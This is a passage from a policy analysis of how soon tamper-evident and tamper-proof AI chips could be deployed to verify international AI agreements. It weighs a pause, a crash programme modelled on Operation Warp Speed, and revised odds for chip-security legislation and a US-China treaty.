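| Tamper-evident enclosures at a first large site | 2029–2031 | Just misses, at best | Yes |
| New secure chips dominant in frontier AI | Late 2030 to late 2034 | No | Perhaps |
| Tamper-proof chips in major data centres | Early 2033 to early 2039 | No | No |

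### The argument that strong hardware will come too late

The pessimistic case has four premises:

1. AI that makes strict international rules necessary could exist by the end of 2028.
2. Rival states would accept such rules only if the hardware could resist a state that was trying to cheat.
3. Hardware that strong cannot be widespread before the early 2030s.
4. Hardware that arrives after the AI is of no use.

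The third premise is the best supported, since even the low end of the 6-to-12-year estimate extends to 2033. The first is plausible under both November forecasts. The second is too strong, because tamper-evident equipment and regular inspections might satisfy states that allow each other's inspectors in.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise. If AI surpasses human researchers in 2027 and governments remain in charge, they will want to know what the world's chips are doing for decades afterwards. Late hardware would be useless only if events soon after 2027 settled who, or what, controlled the future. thezvi considers it a realistic but unlikely possibility that this is settled during 2027. The argument is therefore a good reason not to depend on tamper-proof chips in the next few years, but a weak one to stop developing them.

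### Weaker measures first

Ansari would build governance in layers. Countries would begin with domestic reporting rules and identity checks on cloud customers, then add export controls and chip tracking, and leave the most demanding hardware for a later treaty. Ansari compares this to nuclear arms control, describing that as a move from US-Soviet agreements to a wider treaty. However, the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, four years before the first US-Soviet limits on missiles, though the advice doesn't depend on the comparison.

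The forecasting essay behind the 6-to-12-year estimate also proposes an intermediate stage with tamper-evident enclosures and occasional inspections. It estimates that reaching this stage would take three to eight years from early 2026, adding one to four years of development to Petrie and Aarne's two to four years for a retrofit. Petrie and Aarne's figure already includes development, so the essay probably counts some of the work twice. Even without the double counting, the enclosures would miss a 2027 or 2028 deadline. Until the enclosures were ready, governments would have to rely on location checks, chip registers, power monitoring and inspectors.

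### Installing features before anyone agrees on rules

Chipmakers can save time by including a feature before a government decides how to use it. For example, Nvidia already had Fleet Intelligence when it decided to require foreign neoclouds to use the tool. Martin reported this requirement in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), before Congress had passed any location law. Nvidia will also physically inspect equipment after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

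The same approach could help a treaty. Suppose every accelerator sold from January 2030 contained a general-purpose security processor with spare memory. If governments agreed on a new reporting rule in 2032, developers could implement it on two years' worth of existing chips through a firmware update. Without the processor, the parties would have to wait for a new generation of chips and then for it to replace the older ones.

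Firmware would still leave the chips physically unprotected, and foreign buyers may distrust a dormant feature if they don't know how it will be used later. But a small processor is cheap and could avoid years of delay, so chipmakers should include one even if a treaty seems unlikely.

### How much time a slowdown would have to buy

Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If a superhuman AI researcher would otherwise arrive at the end of 2027, developers would have to delay it by one to three years for the first tamper-evident enclosures to be ready, or by five to 11 years for major data centres to have tamper-proof chips. Companies and governments are much more likely to accept the shorter delay.

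Inspectors would have to verify the slowdown before the new hardware existed. This is more feasible because only a few companies train leading models, and they do it at large sites that inspectors can visit. Verifying a short pause at those companies would also take simpler evidence than verifying a permanent limit on every country.

A slowdown could also delay the replacement of old chips if companies bought fewer new ones. Governments would need to let companies keep buying secure chips for permitted uses, or remove old chips from service.

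### What a crash programme can shorten

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, shows that money and urgency can speed up development. A new vaccine typically takes about ten years to develop. Moderna designed its vaccine in January 2020, gave it to the first volunteer in March and received US authorisation on 18 December, 11 months after the design. The government committed more than $10 billion, backed six vaccines at once and paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

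| Step | Effect of money and priority | Closest step for secure chips |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Little; scientists had studied related viruses for years | Physical defences for large, hot chips |
| Human trials | Limited; doses were four weeks apart, and regulators wanted about two months of follow-up | Making test chips and attacking them in a laboratory |
| Official review | Large; Moderna's took 18 days | The government's certification queue |
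| Manufacturing | Large but incomplete; factories started early, yet output fell short | Building enclosures and chips before testing ends |
| Reaching the public | Partial; full vaccination of half of all Americans took nearly eight months | Replacing or retrofitting installed chips |

The programme saved time mainly by overlapping steps that companies normally take one after another. It could not make the body respond faster to a vaccine, and production fell behind schedule despite a generous budget. The original goal was 300 million doses by January 2021, but the US Government Accountability Office reported that companies had released 63.7 million by the end of that month.

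An emergency hardware programme could likewise fund several enclosure designs at once, start production before certification and move its products to the front of the queue. If it began in January 2027 and halved the 22 months before tape-out in the invented chip calendar, the chip would reach customers in early 2029 instead of January 2030. Suppose every new chip were secure from then on, and growth in capacity slowed to 1.25-fold a year by 2031. Legacy chips would then fall to 10% of capacity around September 2034 instead of mid-2036, but that would still be years after 2028.

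The comparison with the vaccine probably overstates how quickly the hardware could arrive. Vaccine developers could build on years of work on related viruses, while physical defences for accelerators are still unproven. People also wanted the vaccine, at least at first, whereas many chip owners would resist a device that monitors them. In an emergency, a government might order owners to scrap or confine old chips, which would speed up replacement more than better engineering could.

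### Published odds for the main scenarios

In early 2026 the same forecasting essay gave probabilities for five ways secure hardware might spread. Its author described these estimates as largely intuitive and worried that they were somewhat high.

| Scenario | Probability | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| The US requires location checks on exported chips before 2028 | 50% | Chances of 10% for the Chip Security Act, 5% for a similar act, 20% for the annual defence bill and 20% for an executive order |
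| The EU requires hardware-enabled mechanisms before 2029 | 25% | The EU's caution about new technology, set against slow law-making and objections to a trade barrier |
| Allied countries coordinate on tamper-evident or tamper-proof hardware by 2030 | 35% | 20% as preparation for international rules, plus 15% for domestic regulation |
| The US and China sign an AI agreement involving such mechanisms by 2030 | 15% | A 19% forecast for an AI treaty on the prediction site Metaculus |
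| Tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware is on sale before 2030 | 50% | 70% if there is a major government initiative, which is 60% likely, and 15% otherwise |

The essay's first estimate, a 50% chance that at least one of four routes succeeds, now looks far too low. It was rounded up from 45%, which is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 if the four routes are independent. One of the 20% chances was for the defence bill, and congressional leaders have since agreed to put the Chip Security Act in that bill. Raising that chance alone to 90% makes the total about 93%.

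Some doubt remains because Nvidia, with White House support, got a different chip bill removed from the previous year's package, as Eastland recalls. If that happened again, Congress could retry in 2027, when Democrats will hold both chambers (Lau and colleagues), since many Democrats want tighter chip controls. A law that accepts audits instead of location checks, however, would not strictly fit the essay's scenario.

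The outlook for a treaty is worse. The author separately estimated an 18% chance of one, assuming a 60% chance that AI would match humans generally by 2030, and a 10% chance of a treaty if it did and 30% if it didn't. Raising the 60% to 90%, in line with the shorter forecasts, lowers the result to 12%. The essay estimated that having tamper-evident hardware available by 2029 would double the chance of a US-China treaty by 2030, from about 15% to 30%.

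The estimate for allied coordination has changed less. The Match Act would involve negotiations with allies, but about chipmaking tools rather than security features.

The 50% estimate for hardware being on sale before 2030 is hard to defend. A location law would count as a government initiative but would create little demand for enclosures. Even a well-funded retrofit project might not reach its first large site by then, and no project of that size has publicly known funding.
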